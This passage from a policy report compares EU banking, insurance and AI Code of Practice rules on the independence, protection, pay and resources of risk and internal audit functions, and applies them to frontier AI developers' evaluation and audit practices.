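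The deletions would probably change little in practice, because the four conditions and the directive would still require independence. But a bank's lawyer might argue that the EBA removed the word for a reason, and an opening statement would easily prevent this. The committee was asking for consistency more than for stricter rules. In the same submission, it asked the EBA to drop a requirement for independent members in the supervisory function, arguing that CRD VI gives no legal basis for it.

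### Article 271 and the insurers' auditors

Solvency II regulates internal auditors more directly. Article 271 of the Delegated Regulation, reproduced in EIOPA's *Internal audit function*, begins with a ban: the people who carry out the internal audit function "shall not assume any responsibility for any other function". It then allows an exception, under which they may also carry out other key functions if three conditions all hold:

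- The combination is appropriate to the nature, scale and complexity of the risks in the insurer's business.
- It creates no conflict of interest for the people who carry out the internal audit.
- Keeping auditors who do nothing else would cost too much in proportion to the insurer's total administrative expenses.

The exception covers only the other key functions. An auditor can never use it to sell policies or manage investments, however small the insurer.

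The condition on conflicts of interest is the hardest to meet. The same article requires the audit plan to take into account all of the insurer's activities and its complete system of governance, which includes the other key functions. An auditor who is also the compliance officer will therefore eventually have to audit compliance. The insurer could hire an outside firm for that audit, but it would have to persuade its supervisor that this removes the conflict, and the firm's fee would weaken the insurer's argument from cost.

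The bank rule is stricter on this point, since it allows no combination with internal audit, but it has less legal force. The exception in Article 271 would not help a leading AI developer, because a company that spends billions on computing power cannot plausibly claim that a few auditors would cost too much.

EIOPA's guidelines on governance add two provisions under the same heading, *Internal audit function* (2015). Guideline 40 bars internal audit from performing operational functions and protects it from undue influence by any other function, including the other key functions. The insurer's own board may ask internal audit to look into a subject, but it also should not influence how auditors perform an audit, evaluate the results or report them in a way that impairs their independence and impartiality.

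Under Guideline 41, insurers should take adequate measures against conflicts of interest and therefore ensure that auditors recruited from elsewhere in the company do not audit activities they performed "during the timeframe covered by the audit". Neither guideline requires auditors to rotate between subjects. Rotation would address a different problem, the familiarity an auditor develops by auditing the same department for years, even without having worked there.

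Article 268 of the Solvency II Delegated Regulation requires insurers to organise each key function so that it is free from influences that might compromise its objectivity, fairness or independence. For its other key functions, Solvency II has no list like the EBA's four conditions, so supervisors have to work out what this requirement means in each case.

The recent review of Solvency II does not affect these rules yet. Member states apply the amended directive from 30 January 2027. The review also covers the Delegated Regulation, so an insurer that hopes to use the exception after that date should check the amended wording of Article 271.

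### An evaluation team that also designs safeguards

A team of ten might test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, design the filter that blocks dangerous requests, and then test whether the filter works. Because they built the filter, they know where it is likely to break and can fix a weakness the same day they find it. But they also bring the assumptions behind the design to the test, and a poor result would reflect badly on their own work.

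The banking rules would allow such a team, but they would not treat it as an independent control function for the filter, because designing the filter is an operational task within the activity that the team checks. The company would have to count the team as part of the first line and have someone else challenge its results. The boundary between checking and designing is not always obvious, since the EBA expects risk managers to propose ways of reducing risk. An evaluator who reports that the filter misses requests in Portuguese and suggests training it on more languages is still doing second-line work, but if she then assembles the new training data herself, she is helping to design the filter.

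An insurance supervisor would easily reach the same result if the company called the team internal audit, because Guideline 40 bars auditors from operational functions. If the team belonged to risk management, the supervisor could rely only on the general wording of Article 268. It would probably object to the team making the final decision on its own filter, but it could accept the arrangement if other people repeated the most important tests.

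The Code has no rule that separates the people who assess systemic risk from those who mitigate it. Its bar on the monitoring executive may not apply either, because it covers core business activities that may produce systemic risk, and a signatory can argue that building a filter reduces the risk. A chief risk officer could then lead the team that builds the safeguards and also report on how well they work. The board would need a separate assurance provider to learn whether those reports were reliable.

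### A safety researcher who moves into audit

Suppose a researcher moves from the evaluation team to internal audit on 1 July 2026. In October, her new manager asks her to review the company's 2025 evaluations, many of which she designed.

EIOPA's Guideline 41 rules this out because she did the work during the period under review. The EBA's four conditions do not resolve her case, since they concern the tasks that control staff perform now and she no longer does research. A bank would instead apply the twelve-month presumption in the Institute of Internal Auditors' Standards, which also excludes her.

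The two rules give different results when the dates change. If the audit took place in January 2027 and covered only the second half of 2026, Guideline 41's specific ban would not apply, because she had left the team before that period began. But the team might still be using tests she wrote, and the twelve-month presumption would still exclude her. If the company instead waited until autumn 2027 to review the 2025 evaluations, the twelve months would have passed, but Guideline 41 would still exclude her. A careful company would apply both rules and also keep her from auditing anything she designed while it remained in use.

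The Code has no express rule on past work. For signatories that rely on the safe harbour, the twelve-month presumption applies only if the Code's term "internal audit function" incorporates the profession's rules. Otherwise, the best argument against the assignment is that assurance is meant to be separate from ownership. That argument is strong for evaluations she designed and led, and weaker for her former colleagues' work, although her friendships might affect her judgement there too.

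The company may have hired her because nobody else in audit understands the evaluations, and it can still use that knowledge. She can review other teams' work immediately, and she can explain to the colleague who audits her old team how the tests work and where such tests usually go wrong. But the colleague should choose what to examine and write the conclusions.

### A chief scientist who is also the risk officer

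A chief scientist who directs the training of new models may know more about their dangers than anyone else in the company, so a founder might well ask him to be chief risk officer too.

The banking rules clearly prohibit this because he would be managing the activity that his own function is supposed to control, and he would not have distinct responsibility for risk. The exception for small and simple banks would not apply, because it requires that he have no conflict of interest and his two jobs conflict directly. The draft's safeguards for executives who head a control function would not help much either. New performance indicators might make him more cautious, but he would still be reviewing his own decisions.

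Article 271 does not apply, because he is not an internal auditor. Under Article 268, an insurance supervisor would very probably reject the combination, because the person who runs the risky business has an obvious influence over a risk function that he also heads. Article 271 would forbid him from heading internal audit as well, because its exception covers only other key functions and research is not one.

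A large signatory of the Code would lose the presumption of compliance with Measure 8.1 if its chief scientist were the only executive responsible for monitoring. A start-up with 200 employees could plausibly give one person both jobs and keep the presumption, even though its model might be as dangerous as the large company's. An exception based on headcount suits banks and insurers better, because a small bank usually puts less money at risk than a large one.

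Some chief scientists manage nobody, publish papers and advise the chief executive. Despite the title, such a person could serve as risk officer under the Code if they had no say over which models the company trains or releases, and no pay that depended on those models. A small bank's supervisor might accept an equivalent arrangement. A supervisor would want to see who actually approved the last few releases before relying on the organisation chart.

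## Access to the board and protection from dismissal and pay pressure

The second part of independence is that an auditor can report directly to a body above the executives, and that nobody can easily punish her for doing so. Even if she had no part in the work she examines, she can be of little use to the board if executives decide which of her findings it sees, or end her career over a harsh one. She needs both access and protection, because she will hesitate to go to the supervisory board if the chief executive sets her bonus, and protection from dismissal achieves little if her reports go no further than him.

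The financial rules make it harder to dismiss an auditor. Someone other than the executive who wants the dismissal may have to agree to it, or the company may have to explain it to a supervisor. No rule makes dismissal impossible, and none should, because some auditors are bad at their jobs.

### What CRD VI changed

Article 76 of the CRD is the core of the bank rules. Before CRD VI, its guarantees of direct access and protection from removal covered only the head of risk management. The EBA's 2021 Guidelines extended similar protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit, but as guidance. Without the supervisory function's approval, a bank "must not" remove the head of risk management and "should not" remove the other two.

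Paragraphs 5 and 6 of the amended article require all three control functions to be independent of the bank's operations, with enough authority and resources and direct access to the supervisory function. Paragraph 6 also forbids a bank to remove the head of any of the three without the supervisory function's prior approval. Heads of internal audit used to depend on guidelines for this protection but now have it in law.

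CRD VI, formally *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024), applies from 11 January 2026, with later dates for some parts. Auditors in countries that missed the deadline had to wait for national legislation. Luxembourg's government approved its bill only on 13 February 2026, according to the parliamentary file, the Chamber of Deputies' *8705* (2026). In the meantime, auditors there had to rely on older national rules and the 2021 Guidelines.

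### Reaching the supervisory board

The heads of a bank's control functions can go directly to the supervisory function, without an executive's permission, to raise concerns and to warn it of developments that threaten the bank. They can still report through the usual lines.

The 2025 draft of the Guidelines tightens this rule slightly. The EBA appears to delete the words "where necessary", which let a chief executive argue that a head had not needed to bypass him. Banks would also record the right of access in their map of duties and in each head's statement of duties, where a supervisor can find it. But the EBA also seems to be planning to delete the 2021 sentence that makes the three heads directly accountable to the management body, which reviews their performance. That sentence is missing from the redrafted paragraph as the EBF quotes it.

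Neither version expressly gives the heads a right to meet the supervisory function in private. The head of internal audit can get one indirectly. Under the Guidelines, internal auditors should follow professional standards, such as the IIA's, and the IIA's standards have the board meet the head of internal audit without senior management present. For chief risk officers, there is only the more general expectation that the supervisory function can communicate with them directly on key risks.

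Access to the board is also less useful if the person contacted is an executive. Under the old rules, a supervisor could authorise one person to be both chair and chief executive. CRD VI ends that option (Clifford Chance, *CRD6*, 2024). Under the EBA's stricter draft, the chair should have no executive duties, and a former chief executive should normally wait three years before moving to the board's supervisory side.

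The banks objected to both additions. The EBF pointed out that CRD VI bars a chair only from being chief executive, and that some national laws allow a chair with other executive duties. It cited a 2020 research summary by David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford, who concluded that an independent chair is not a material indicator of a firm's performance or the quality of its governance. That research concerns average results across companies, so it provides little evidence about what happens when an auditor wants to report the executive who chairs the meeting. The waiting period has a similar purpose, since a chief executive who became chair last year would be hearing complaints about his own decisions. The German Banking Industry Committee had a reasonable legal case in replying that the directive contains no such waiting period, and that existing EBA guidelines merely treat a recent executive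 as not independent.

For insurers, the duty to report is firmer, but it is less certain who receives the report. Under Article 268 of the Delegated Regulation, each key function reports to the "administrative, management or supervisory body", and the people who perform it must promptly tell that body about any major problem in their area. Because this is a duty rather than a permission, an auditor can tell an angry chief executive that she had no choice. But national law determines which body this phrase means in a two-tier company, and if it doesn't specify one, the phrase means the management board. An insurer's auditor may therefore comply fully by reporting to the executives she has criticised.

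The Code is clearer than Solvency II on this point because it directs assurance to the supervisory function or another independent body. It does not specify whether the assurer can approach that body on her own initiative, meet it in private or stop an executive from editing her report before the body receives it. A signatory could let its chief executive present the assurer's findings and still argue that the supervisory function had received its assurance.

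### What the board must do with a finding

A board can also undermine an auditor by accepting her report and doing nothing about it. Solvency II deals with this most directly. Article 47(3), reproduced in EIOPA's *Internal audit*, requires the insurer's board to determine what to do about "each of the internal audit findings and recommendations" and to ensure that those actions are carried out. The board may decide that a finding needs no action, but it has to take that decision itself. If the problem later causes a loss, the supervisor can ask who decided not to act. Article 271 also requires the auditors to check whether the company has done what the board decided.

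The bank rules cover the report in more detail and individual findings in less. Control functions regularly send the management body written reports on major deficiencies. For each new deficiency, the report sets out the risks, assesses the impact and recommends corrective measures. The management body should then follow up "in a timely and effective manner" and require adequate remedies. All audit recommendations, including minor ones, also go through a formal follow-up procedure in which managers report on progress.

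Suppose the auditor from the earlier example finds that in three of the last five releases the research team ran its most important tests after the company had fixed the launch date. At an insurer, the board would have to decide what to do about that finding. At a bank, the board would have to require a remedy, and a manager would have to report on whether it had worked. Under the Code, assurance ends once the supervisory function has heard whether the company's processes are adequate. The supervisory function is responsible for overseeing those processes, so ignoring a serious finding would be hard to defend, but no measure requires it to respond to the assurer or record why it did nothing.

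### Objection, escalation and veto

The power to block a decision matters a great deal for a chief risk officer, who sees decisions while the company can still change them. An internal auditor does not need that power, because she usually examines decisions after they are made.

A bank's head of risk management normally cannot block a decision. The Guidelines give him the right to challenge decisions by managers and by the management body itself, and the bank formally documents the grounds for his objection. His negative view also triggers a stricter approval procedure. A bank may grant him a veto, but only over decisions taken below the management body, such as a single loan or a limit on one type of investment. The bank then has to define what the veto covers, how the business can appeal and when the management body steps in.

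Under the bank rules, the risk management function also reports its findings directly to the management body before the bank decides on a material change or an exceptional transaction. If a business unit breaches a risk limit, the function independently assesses the cause, recommends a remedy and plays a key role in ensuring that someone at the right level decides on the recommendation. It reports material breaches directly to the supervisory function.

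If these rules applied in the earlier example, the risk officer would put in writing that the model had scored too close to the danger threshold. The research head could no longer approve the release alone, and more senior people would decide after seeing the risk officer's objection. They could still launch on the planned date, but if the model later helped someone build a weapon, the written objection would show that they had been warned.

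A veto would be a stronger safeguard at the moment of decision. However, a risk officer with a veto shares responsibility for everything he lets through, and he may become reluctant to admit later that he should have stopped something. Business managers may also take less care if they think catching danger is his job. A general veto would also fit badly with the EBA's principle that the business stays accountable for its decisions. Finally, the more a risk officer can block, the more the executives gain by appointing someone compliant, so a veto is of little use unless someone other than the executives controls his appointment and dismissal.

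Solvency II gives an insurer's risk management function no veto. The function monitors and reports on risks and advises the board, including on strategy, mergers and major investments. Like the other key functions, it must report major problems promptly. The Code does not mention a veto either. Under Commitment 4, a signatory proceeds with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the Code does not require the monitoring executive's consent. It also does not require the company to record the executive's objection or refer a disputed release to a higher level.

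### Who appoints and who may dismiss

Article 76(6) requires the supervisory function's approval before a bank removes the head of a control function. Prior approval matters because a supervisory board that learns of a dismissal afterwards can only object. The article gives that body no equivalent say over appointments, so a chief executive who cannot remove an auditor without approval can still choose an agreeable one when the post falls vacant. The Guidelines call only for banks to have documented processes for filling these posts and for withdrawing the holder's responsibilities. Under the IIA's standards, which again go further, the board should authorise both the appointment and the removal.

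German banks are uneasy about involving supervisory boards in the organisation below the management board. The German Banking Industry Committee objected to a part of the draft that would have the management body approve the map of duties. It said that requiring the supervisory board's approval would be unlawful under two-tier company law, because assigning roles below the top level is an operational matter for the executives. That is a fair general description of German company law, but the directive deliberately makes an exception for removing the heads of control functions, because the executives have a personal interest in that decision.

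A chief risk officer who sits on the management board has different protection. In a German stock corporation, only the supervisory board can dismiss a management board member, and only for good cause. The EBF argues that such an officer has enough independence and seniority to head the function, provided that other duties do not compromise that independence. The officer is senior and protected from the chief executive, but shares responsibility for the management board's decisions and so may find it awkward to warn the supervisory board about colleagues.

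Neither Solvency II nor its Delegated Regulation requires anyone outside the executive to approve the dismissal of a key function's head. An insurer's auditor could argue that the threat of dismissal is the kind of influence Article 268 is meant to protect her function from. This is a good argument, but she or the supervisor has to make it, often after she has lost her job. National law or the insurer's own rules may protect her better. The Code has no rule on who appoints or dismisses an assurer, and its example of non-retaliation concerns people who inform the authorities.

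### Pay

The EBA requires that the pay of control staff not depend on the activities they check. Article 275 of the Delegated Regulation similarly requires insurers to keep the variable pay of staff in the four key functions independent of the performance of the units and areas under their control. The insurers' rule is directly binding, but the bank rule covers fixed salary as well as bonuses.

These rules are harder to apply to an internal auditor, who checks the whole company, than to a compliance officer who monitors one sales department. The auditor can safely receive a bonus for completing her audit plan, but not one that rises with sales of life insurance. It is less clear whether her bonus can depend on the insurer's total profit. Article 275 allows performance-related pay to reflect the company's overall result, but every part of that result comes from units she audits. The cautious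 option is to base her bonus only on the quality of her own work. The same difficulty arises for an assurer at an AI company who holds shares in it.

Separating pay from profit also does not stop an executive from using pay as punishment. A chief executive can still call the auditor uncooperative in her annual appraisal and halve her bonus. To prevent this, someone else has to set or check her pay. The EBA's draft would therefore have the supervisory function directly oversee the pay of the heads of control functions.

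Both banking associations want the EBA to change "remuneration" to "remuneration system". They say the supervisory function oversees how the bank sets pay in general, not what an individual receives. The EBF also asks how the rule could work in a one-tier company, and suggests mentioning the remuneration committee as an alternative.

The suggestion about the committee is sensible, but the wider objection is weak. Since 2013 the CRD has provided for the remuneration committee, or the supervisory function where there is no such committee, to directly oversee the pay of senior risk management and compliance officers. The associations' wording would also remove most of the benefit, because a pay system can have fair rules and still let a chief executive give a bad rating to one inconvenient person.

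The Code has no rule against tying assurers' pay to the success of the models they examine, and its example about suitable incentives probably does not cover them.

### The supervisor as backstop

All these safeguards depend on the members of the supervisory function wanting to hear bad news. Members who are loyal to the chief executive can approve the dismissals he or she wants and leave audit reports unread. Financial regulation also gives a public authority the power to intervene.

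The supervisor's influence begins with appointments. Under CRD VI, banks assess whether their key function holders are suitable, and the supervisor makes its own assessment of a narrower group. According to the EBF, that group consists of the heads of the control functions and the chief financial officer. PwC's *Suitability weiter geschärft* explains that German law calls them "holders of special key functions" unless they are also managing directors. The EBF would like banks' own assessments to cover only this group too, because it fears that national supervisors will otherwise differ on who must be assessed.

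A suitability assessment makes it harder for a chief executive to replace a troublesome auditor with an unqualified friend. But it mainly covers knowledge, experience and reputation, so a well-qualified candidate who avoids arguments may still pass. Article 42 of Solvency II sets a comparable test for insurers, requiring the people responsible for key functions to be "fit and proper", meaning competent and of good repute.

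The bank and insurer rules differ more on departures. Under the EBA Guidelines, a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor when the supervisory function has approved the removal of a control head, and give the main reasons. The Guidelines set no such duty for smaller banks. Under Article 42, every insurer must notify its supervisor when a different person becomes responsible for a key function, and supply the information needed to assess the new person. It has to say why the previous person left only if that person was no longer fit and proper. Insurance supervisors are therefore told about more departures than banking supervisors are, but usually receive less information about each.

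The function head can also contact the supervisor herself. Under the Guidelines, banking supervisors should set up protected channels for staff to report breaches, although they may encourage people to try the bank's internal procedure first. For insurers, EIOPA's governance guidelines suggest that the internal audit policy cover, where appropriate, the steps the head of internal audit takes before she informs the supervisor. Such a procedure makes this contact seem normal, but it could also delay her if the first step is to tell the chief executive.

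CRD VI also puts some pressure on the auditor to speak up, since it extends the penalty regime to key function holders, as Clifford Chance notes. The EBA's draft adds that if something goes wrong in their area, individuals should be able to show that they took reasonable steps. A head of internal audit who kept quiet to please the chief executive would find that difficult. The EBF objects that this shifts the burden of proof onto the individual without any basis in the directive, and that vague words such as "issue" could deter good candidates. That deterrent effect is plausible, particularly for people who would answer for a function without controlling its budget.

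Supervisors can also have conflicts of interest. An official who hopes to work for a bank may not want to side with its auditor. The Council of the European Union's text of CRD VI calls for supervisory staff to declare their interests every year. The German Banking Industry Committee notes that the directive also imposes a waiting period of six to twelve months on staff who move to a bank.

The AI Office has no comparable role under the Code. It does not vet assurers, and signatories do not have to tell it when they appoint an assurer or when one leaves. It can demand documents about a dismissal, but only once it has learned of the dismissal.

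### The industry's objections and the EBA's answer

The banks' main general complaint is that the EBA is turning guidance into law. The ESBG, which represents savings banks, says the draft added governance obligations beyond those in CRD VI before member states had transposed the directive. ABBL (2025), the Luxembourg bankers' association, asked for more clarity, consistency and proportionality. *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* warns of "de facto binding obligations" that conflict with national company law.

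The EBA's only known answers come from banks' accounts of a public hearing on 5 September 2025, two months before the consultation closed. According to the German Banking Industry Committee, the EBA said that it wanted to guide banks rather than bind them. The committee replied that the text binds them. It also reports that the EBA defended the waiting period for former chief executives by pointing to its existing guidelines on suitability. After the hearing, the EBF expected the EBA to clarify how the compliance function's work differs from the legal department's. The EBA has not replied in writing. In late November 2026, EBA's *Consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* (2025) listed 22 responses but no final guidelines.

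The complaint is convincing for some of the paperwork, such as the signed statements of duties, but it barely affects the most important protections. The directive itself provides for direct access to the supervisory function and for that function's approval of removals, so both would remain even if the EBA withdrew every paragraph the banks dislike. The rules on the chair, the waiting period and the supervisory function's oversight of individual pay are more open to challenge, because the EBA is adding detail there that the banks say the directive does not support.

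### Replacing a head of internal audit after a critical report

Suppose the head of internal audit at a large German bank reports that traders exceeded their risk limits eleven times last year, and that the chief executive knew about four of the breaches. A month later, the chief executive wants to replace the head of internal audit, saying the department needs "fresh energy".

He needs the supervisory board's approval to dismiss her, and its members can compare the date of his request with the date of her report. If they approve, the bank promptly tells its supervisor about the decision and the main reasons for it. It then has to find a successor who passes both its own suitability assessment and the supervisor's. Her findings on the eleven breaches remain subject to formal follow-up even if she is dismissed.

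Now suppose that she works for an insurer and has found that it sets aside too little money for future claims. EU law does not require the chief executive to ask the supervisory board before he replaces her, but the insurer must notify its supervisor of the change and provide information about her successor. If the chief executive says that she was incompetent, the insurer must also report that it replaced her because she was no longer fit and proper, and the supervisor may well ask for evidence. If he says that the company wanted a change of style, Article 42 requires no explanation, so he has good reason to say that instead. Here too, the board must still decide what to do about each of her findings after she leaves, but in a two-tier company that board may consist of the chief executive and his colleagues.

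At either company, he would probably find it easiest to negotiate her departure. He offers her a year's salary and a warm reference if she resigns and keeps the reasons confidential. She accepts because she knows he will make her life unpleasant if she refuses. Formally, nobody has removed her, and the bank can argue that its supervisory board had nothing to approve and that the bank need not give its supervisor reasons. A strict supervisor might treat a resignation under pressure as a removal, but Article 76(6) contains no such rule.

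The rules on severance pay do not prevent such a deal. Article 275 requires an insurer's termination payments to reflect performance over the whole period of employment and not to reward failure, and the CRD has a similar rule for banks. A good auditor has not failed, so a generous payment to her is easy to justify. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, the confidentiality clause cannot take away her right to report a breach of law that the directive covers. But she may stay silent anyway, because she does not know this or because she wants to work in the industry again.

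The supervisor will still notice that the post has a new holder, because it has to assess the successor. Its most useful step would be to ask the departing auditor why she left, but neither regime requires it to. A supervisory board could close much of the gap itself by requiring its approval for any early departure of a control head, voluntary or not, and a private conversation with the person leaving.

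A chief executive can also sideline the head of internal audit without formally dismissing her. He might appoint a "chief assurance officer" above her, so that she keeps her title and salary but no longer speaks to the supervisory board. In a bank, this may count as removal, because she may no longer be the head of the function as CRD VI defines it. If she has a fixed-term contract, he can let it expire and argue that this is not a dismissal.

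The chief executive of an AI developer that has signed the Code could dismiss the head of internal audit the day after her report without asking the supervisory function or telling the AI Office, unless national law or the company's own rules provide otherwise. If he abolished her post or changed its reporting line, the company would probably have to update its Framework and explain the change to the AI Office, but it would not have to update the Framework if he only replaced her with someone more compliant.

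## Resources, information and technical knowledge

An auditor who depends on the people she checks for staff, data, computing power or judgement is independent only in form. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example reports directly to the supervisory board, and no executive can dismiss her. She asks the head of research for the records of the biological-weapons tests and receives a four-page summary. She asks for help with the scores, and the head of research lends her one of the testers. Nobody has threatened her or lied to her, but her report will contain only what the research team chose to tell her.

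The EBA writes in the background to its 2025 draft that banks' internal control functions "often lacked appropriate resources, status and/or expertise" at the time of the financial crisis.

### Rights to staff, data and computing power

Under Measure 8.2 of the Code, a signatory's management body oversees the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1, including assurers. The resources listed are people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. According to the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy, lists of this kind are a minimum, so a signatory that gives its assurer no computing power may fall short. The signatory could reply that the list describes the whole allocation, and that each person needs only what suits their task.

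The amount of resources has to be "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the signatory's models. Because the Measure refers to the management body as a whole, the executives could set the budget of the person who judges their work. The Measure also has no rule on how to divide resources between those who own the risk and those who check it, so a signatory could spend generously on its safety testers and give the assurer one assistant.

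The EBA Guidelines are more detailed. Control functions should have enough qualified staff, continuing training and suitable computer systems. Internal auditors' qualifications, tools and methods should suit the complexity of the bank's risks. The auditors should have "unfettered institution-wide access" to buildings, records, documents and information, including the minutes of all committees. In an AI company, such minutes would show what the executives knew when they approved a release.

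Insurers have the firmest rule. Article 268 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) gives the people in all four key functions "the necessary authority, resources and expertise", the right to speak to any member of staff on their own initiative, and unrestricted access to all relevant information they need for their work. Because the access covers only relevant information, an executive could still argue that a document is irrelevant. The Commission has since amended the regulation, but the changes outlined in Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026) mainly concern valuation and capital. The amending act's full title, given in the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation of 29 October 2025* (2026), mentions proportionality but not governance.

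Only the Code lists computing power among the resources that a company allocates to internal assurance. A bank's auditor can usually check a sample of loans on an ordinary computer, but an auditor who wants to repeat a test on an advanced model needs chips that the company's researchers also want. The financial rules guarantee access to information, whereas the Code treats it as another resource for the company to allocate in an appropriate amount.

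The rules on knowledge differ in a similar way. Solvency II requires the people in a key function to have the expertise themselves, whereas the Code requires "access to" knowledge, which may be someone else's. A signatory could plausibly comply by letting its assurer ask questions of the researchers being checked.

The Code is more specific about the teams that test models than about assurers. Under Appendix 3.4, testing teams receive suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, as well as past results, computing power and engineering support. They also get enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. It lists examples of suitable qualifications, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience in the field. None of these provisions apply to assurers, although an auditor wanting to repeat a test could reasonably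 ask for the same conditions.

### Levels and frequency of audit

The resources, information and technical knowledge an auditor needs depend on what she examines. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025), Francesca Gomez and four colleagues distinguish model-level, system-level and governance-level audits.

A model-level audit checks claims about the model itself, such as whether a test for dangerous abilities shows what the model can really do. It comes closest to the source of the risk. But it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.

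A system-level audit examines the defences around the model, such as protection against theft, monitoring for misuse and the response to incidents. Auditors can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity for much of this work. They can find out whether the company would notice an attack that got past the model's safeguards, but not how often attacks get past them.

A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have and who can stop them. It relies mainly on interviews and documents, so it is the cheapest kind, and its findings stay valid longest. But on its own it can badly mislead a board. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but had not patched known weaknesses that hackers then exploited. They consider combining all three levels of audit the most resilient option and the most expensive.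 Their sample audit plan sets aside 100 days for a test of dangerous cyber abilities, 100 for the filters that block harmful answers and 80 for incident response, which together is more than one person works in a year.

Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. But Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between a developer's major model releases. At that rate, an annual audit would cover three releases at once and reach the first very late. They suggest annual audits for governance and other things that change slowly. Faster-moving areas might need an audit every three or six months after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They advise against auditing every area this often, because each audit takes up the safety teams' time. Software could continuously check some controls, such as who has logged in to which system, but somebody would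 have to audit the software.

The company could also order a short review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives weaker assurance. Even this would be too slow for the release in the earlier example, which was three weeks away, so it would be up to the risk officer and the executives to stop it.

### Four kinds of information

Gomez and colleagues sort the information that auditors need into four tiers. Structural information, such as organisation charts, policies and board minutes, describes what the company intends. Procedural information covers the detailed instructions and test methods meant to carry out those intentions. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what people actually do. Technical information includes logs, raw test results and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which a thief would need to copy it.

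The technical tier is the most useful for judging a model and the most dangerous to leak. But an auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. In the paper's example, the Boeing 737 MAX, audits found that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures.

Auditors call an opinion backed by sufficient evidence "reasonable assurance" and a weaker one "limited assurance". If a company withholds technical information, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects her conclusions. This is good advice, but busy directors may not notice the difference between "the tests were sound" and "we found nothing wrong in the documents we saw". The auditor should therefore say what evidence was missing in the first paragraph of her report.

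### Employees, outside firms or both

An in-house audit team knows the company and works within its security system, but outsiders may not trust its findings. An outside firm can start quickly, has experience of running audits and looks more independent, but it knows the company less well, and the company has to share its secrets with it. The British online bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later combined outside auditors with its own, and was doing most of the work in-house by 2024.

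Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement, known as co-sourcing, for AI developers. A permanent head of internal audit decides what to examine, reports to the board and follows up the findings. She brings in outside specialists for work her own staff cannot do, and can keep the most sensitive material herself. The paper rates the risks of co-sourcing as low, except for information security, which it rates as medium. The banking rules are compatible with this model, since the EBA lets outside providers perform a control function's tasks while the head of the function and the management body remain responsible for them.

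Co-sourcing protects secrets partly by limiting the evidence that outside specialists see. If a specialist sees mainly the company's answers to a set of questions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, his opinion depends on those answers. The head of audit can check them against the logs, but she hired the specialist because she could not interpret such material alone. The restriction therefore does the most harm in audits that rely heavily on the specialist's expertise.

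It would be better to bring the specialist to the evidence. The paper describes a "clean room", a closed computer system that records all the specialist's activity and prevents him from copying or sending anything. A company can also limit how long he has access and how much he can read. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, read the hidden reasoning of two models. These precautions make large-scale copying difficult, although the specialist can still remember what he has read.

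A clean room creates another problem if the research team can see its records, because the team can then tell what the auditor suspects. The Code bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, but it has no such rule for auditors. Only the security staff and the head of audit should receive the records.

Executives who dislike an audit could also cite security rules as an excuse to deny auditors access. Under Appendix 4 of the Code, signatories should restrict access to unreleased weights to the people who require it. But auditors seldom need to handle the weights themselves, and nothing in the appendix stops a company from counting its auditor among those people.

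Commercial conflicts are harder to avoid. Gomez and colleagues warn that an outside auditor may also sell the company consulting or software, a problem familiar to banking supervisors. A permanent head of audit can choose another firm if one has a conflict, but few organisations can test models for dangerous abilities, and developers already hire many of them. A specialist reviewing a test may have designed it, or may hope to win the contract for the next one.

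The head of audit should at least exclude anyone who worked on the test, ask specialists what other income they receive from the company, and pay them from a budget that the research department does not control. She could also use the Code's definition of an "independent external" evaluator, which rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. Co-sourcing is still the best of the three arrangements if she takes these precautions, but otherwise the company has the disadvantages of an outside firm and little of the independence.

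### Auditing one dangerous-capability evaluation

Suppose the company's Framework makes four promises about its biological-weapons test. The testers will use the version of the model the company plans to release and a version without safeguards. They will try as hard as a skilled attacker would to draw out the dangerous ability. They will have at least 20 working days, and will finish before the company announces a launch date. The auditor wants to know whether the company kept these promises for its latest release.

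| What she needs | What she can find out | What she can conclude if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The test plan and the minutes of the release decision | What the testers planned, and when executives fixed the launch date | The dates of the tests, but not whether the launch date was already fixed |
| Complete logs, including abandoned runs | How long the tests took, which settings the team used and whether it dropped any results | The team's own report describes a proper test |
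| Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models | Whether they are the same version | The team tested a model, but possibly a different one |
| Private interviews with the testers | Whether anyone rushed them or told them to stop | The records are in order, but they may leave something out |
| The model's raw answers, in a sample that she selects | Whether low scores reflect a lack of ability or a faulty test | The team ran the test, but the score may be wrong |
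| Access to the model and computing time | Whether a harder attempt produces a higher score | The team followed its method, but the method may have been too weak |

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. A security engineer can calculate it while the auditor watches, so the auditor never has to touch the weights. Somebody has to explain any mismatch, but it does not prove that the company broke its promise, since the company may have made a harmless late change.

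She should select the raw answers herself, and she needs a fairly large sample. Suppose a software fault spoiled 5% of the runs, so that the model scored zero on tasks it could have solved. The score in the earlier example was just below the threshold, so this fault might change the result. If she examines five runs at random, she has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one spoiled run. With 60 runs, the chance is about 95%. Signatories include at least five random samples per test in their report to the AI Office, which can ask for more.

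An internal auditor could check a model test by rerunning only the tasks that the model nearly solved, with better instructions and tools. But if she has to ask the head of research for computing time, the head of research learns what she doubts and can delay the request until after the launch. The supervisory board can prevent this by approving a fixed allowance of computing time for internal audit each year.

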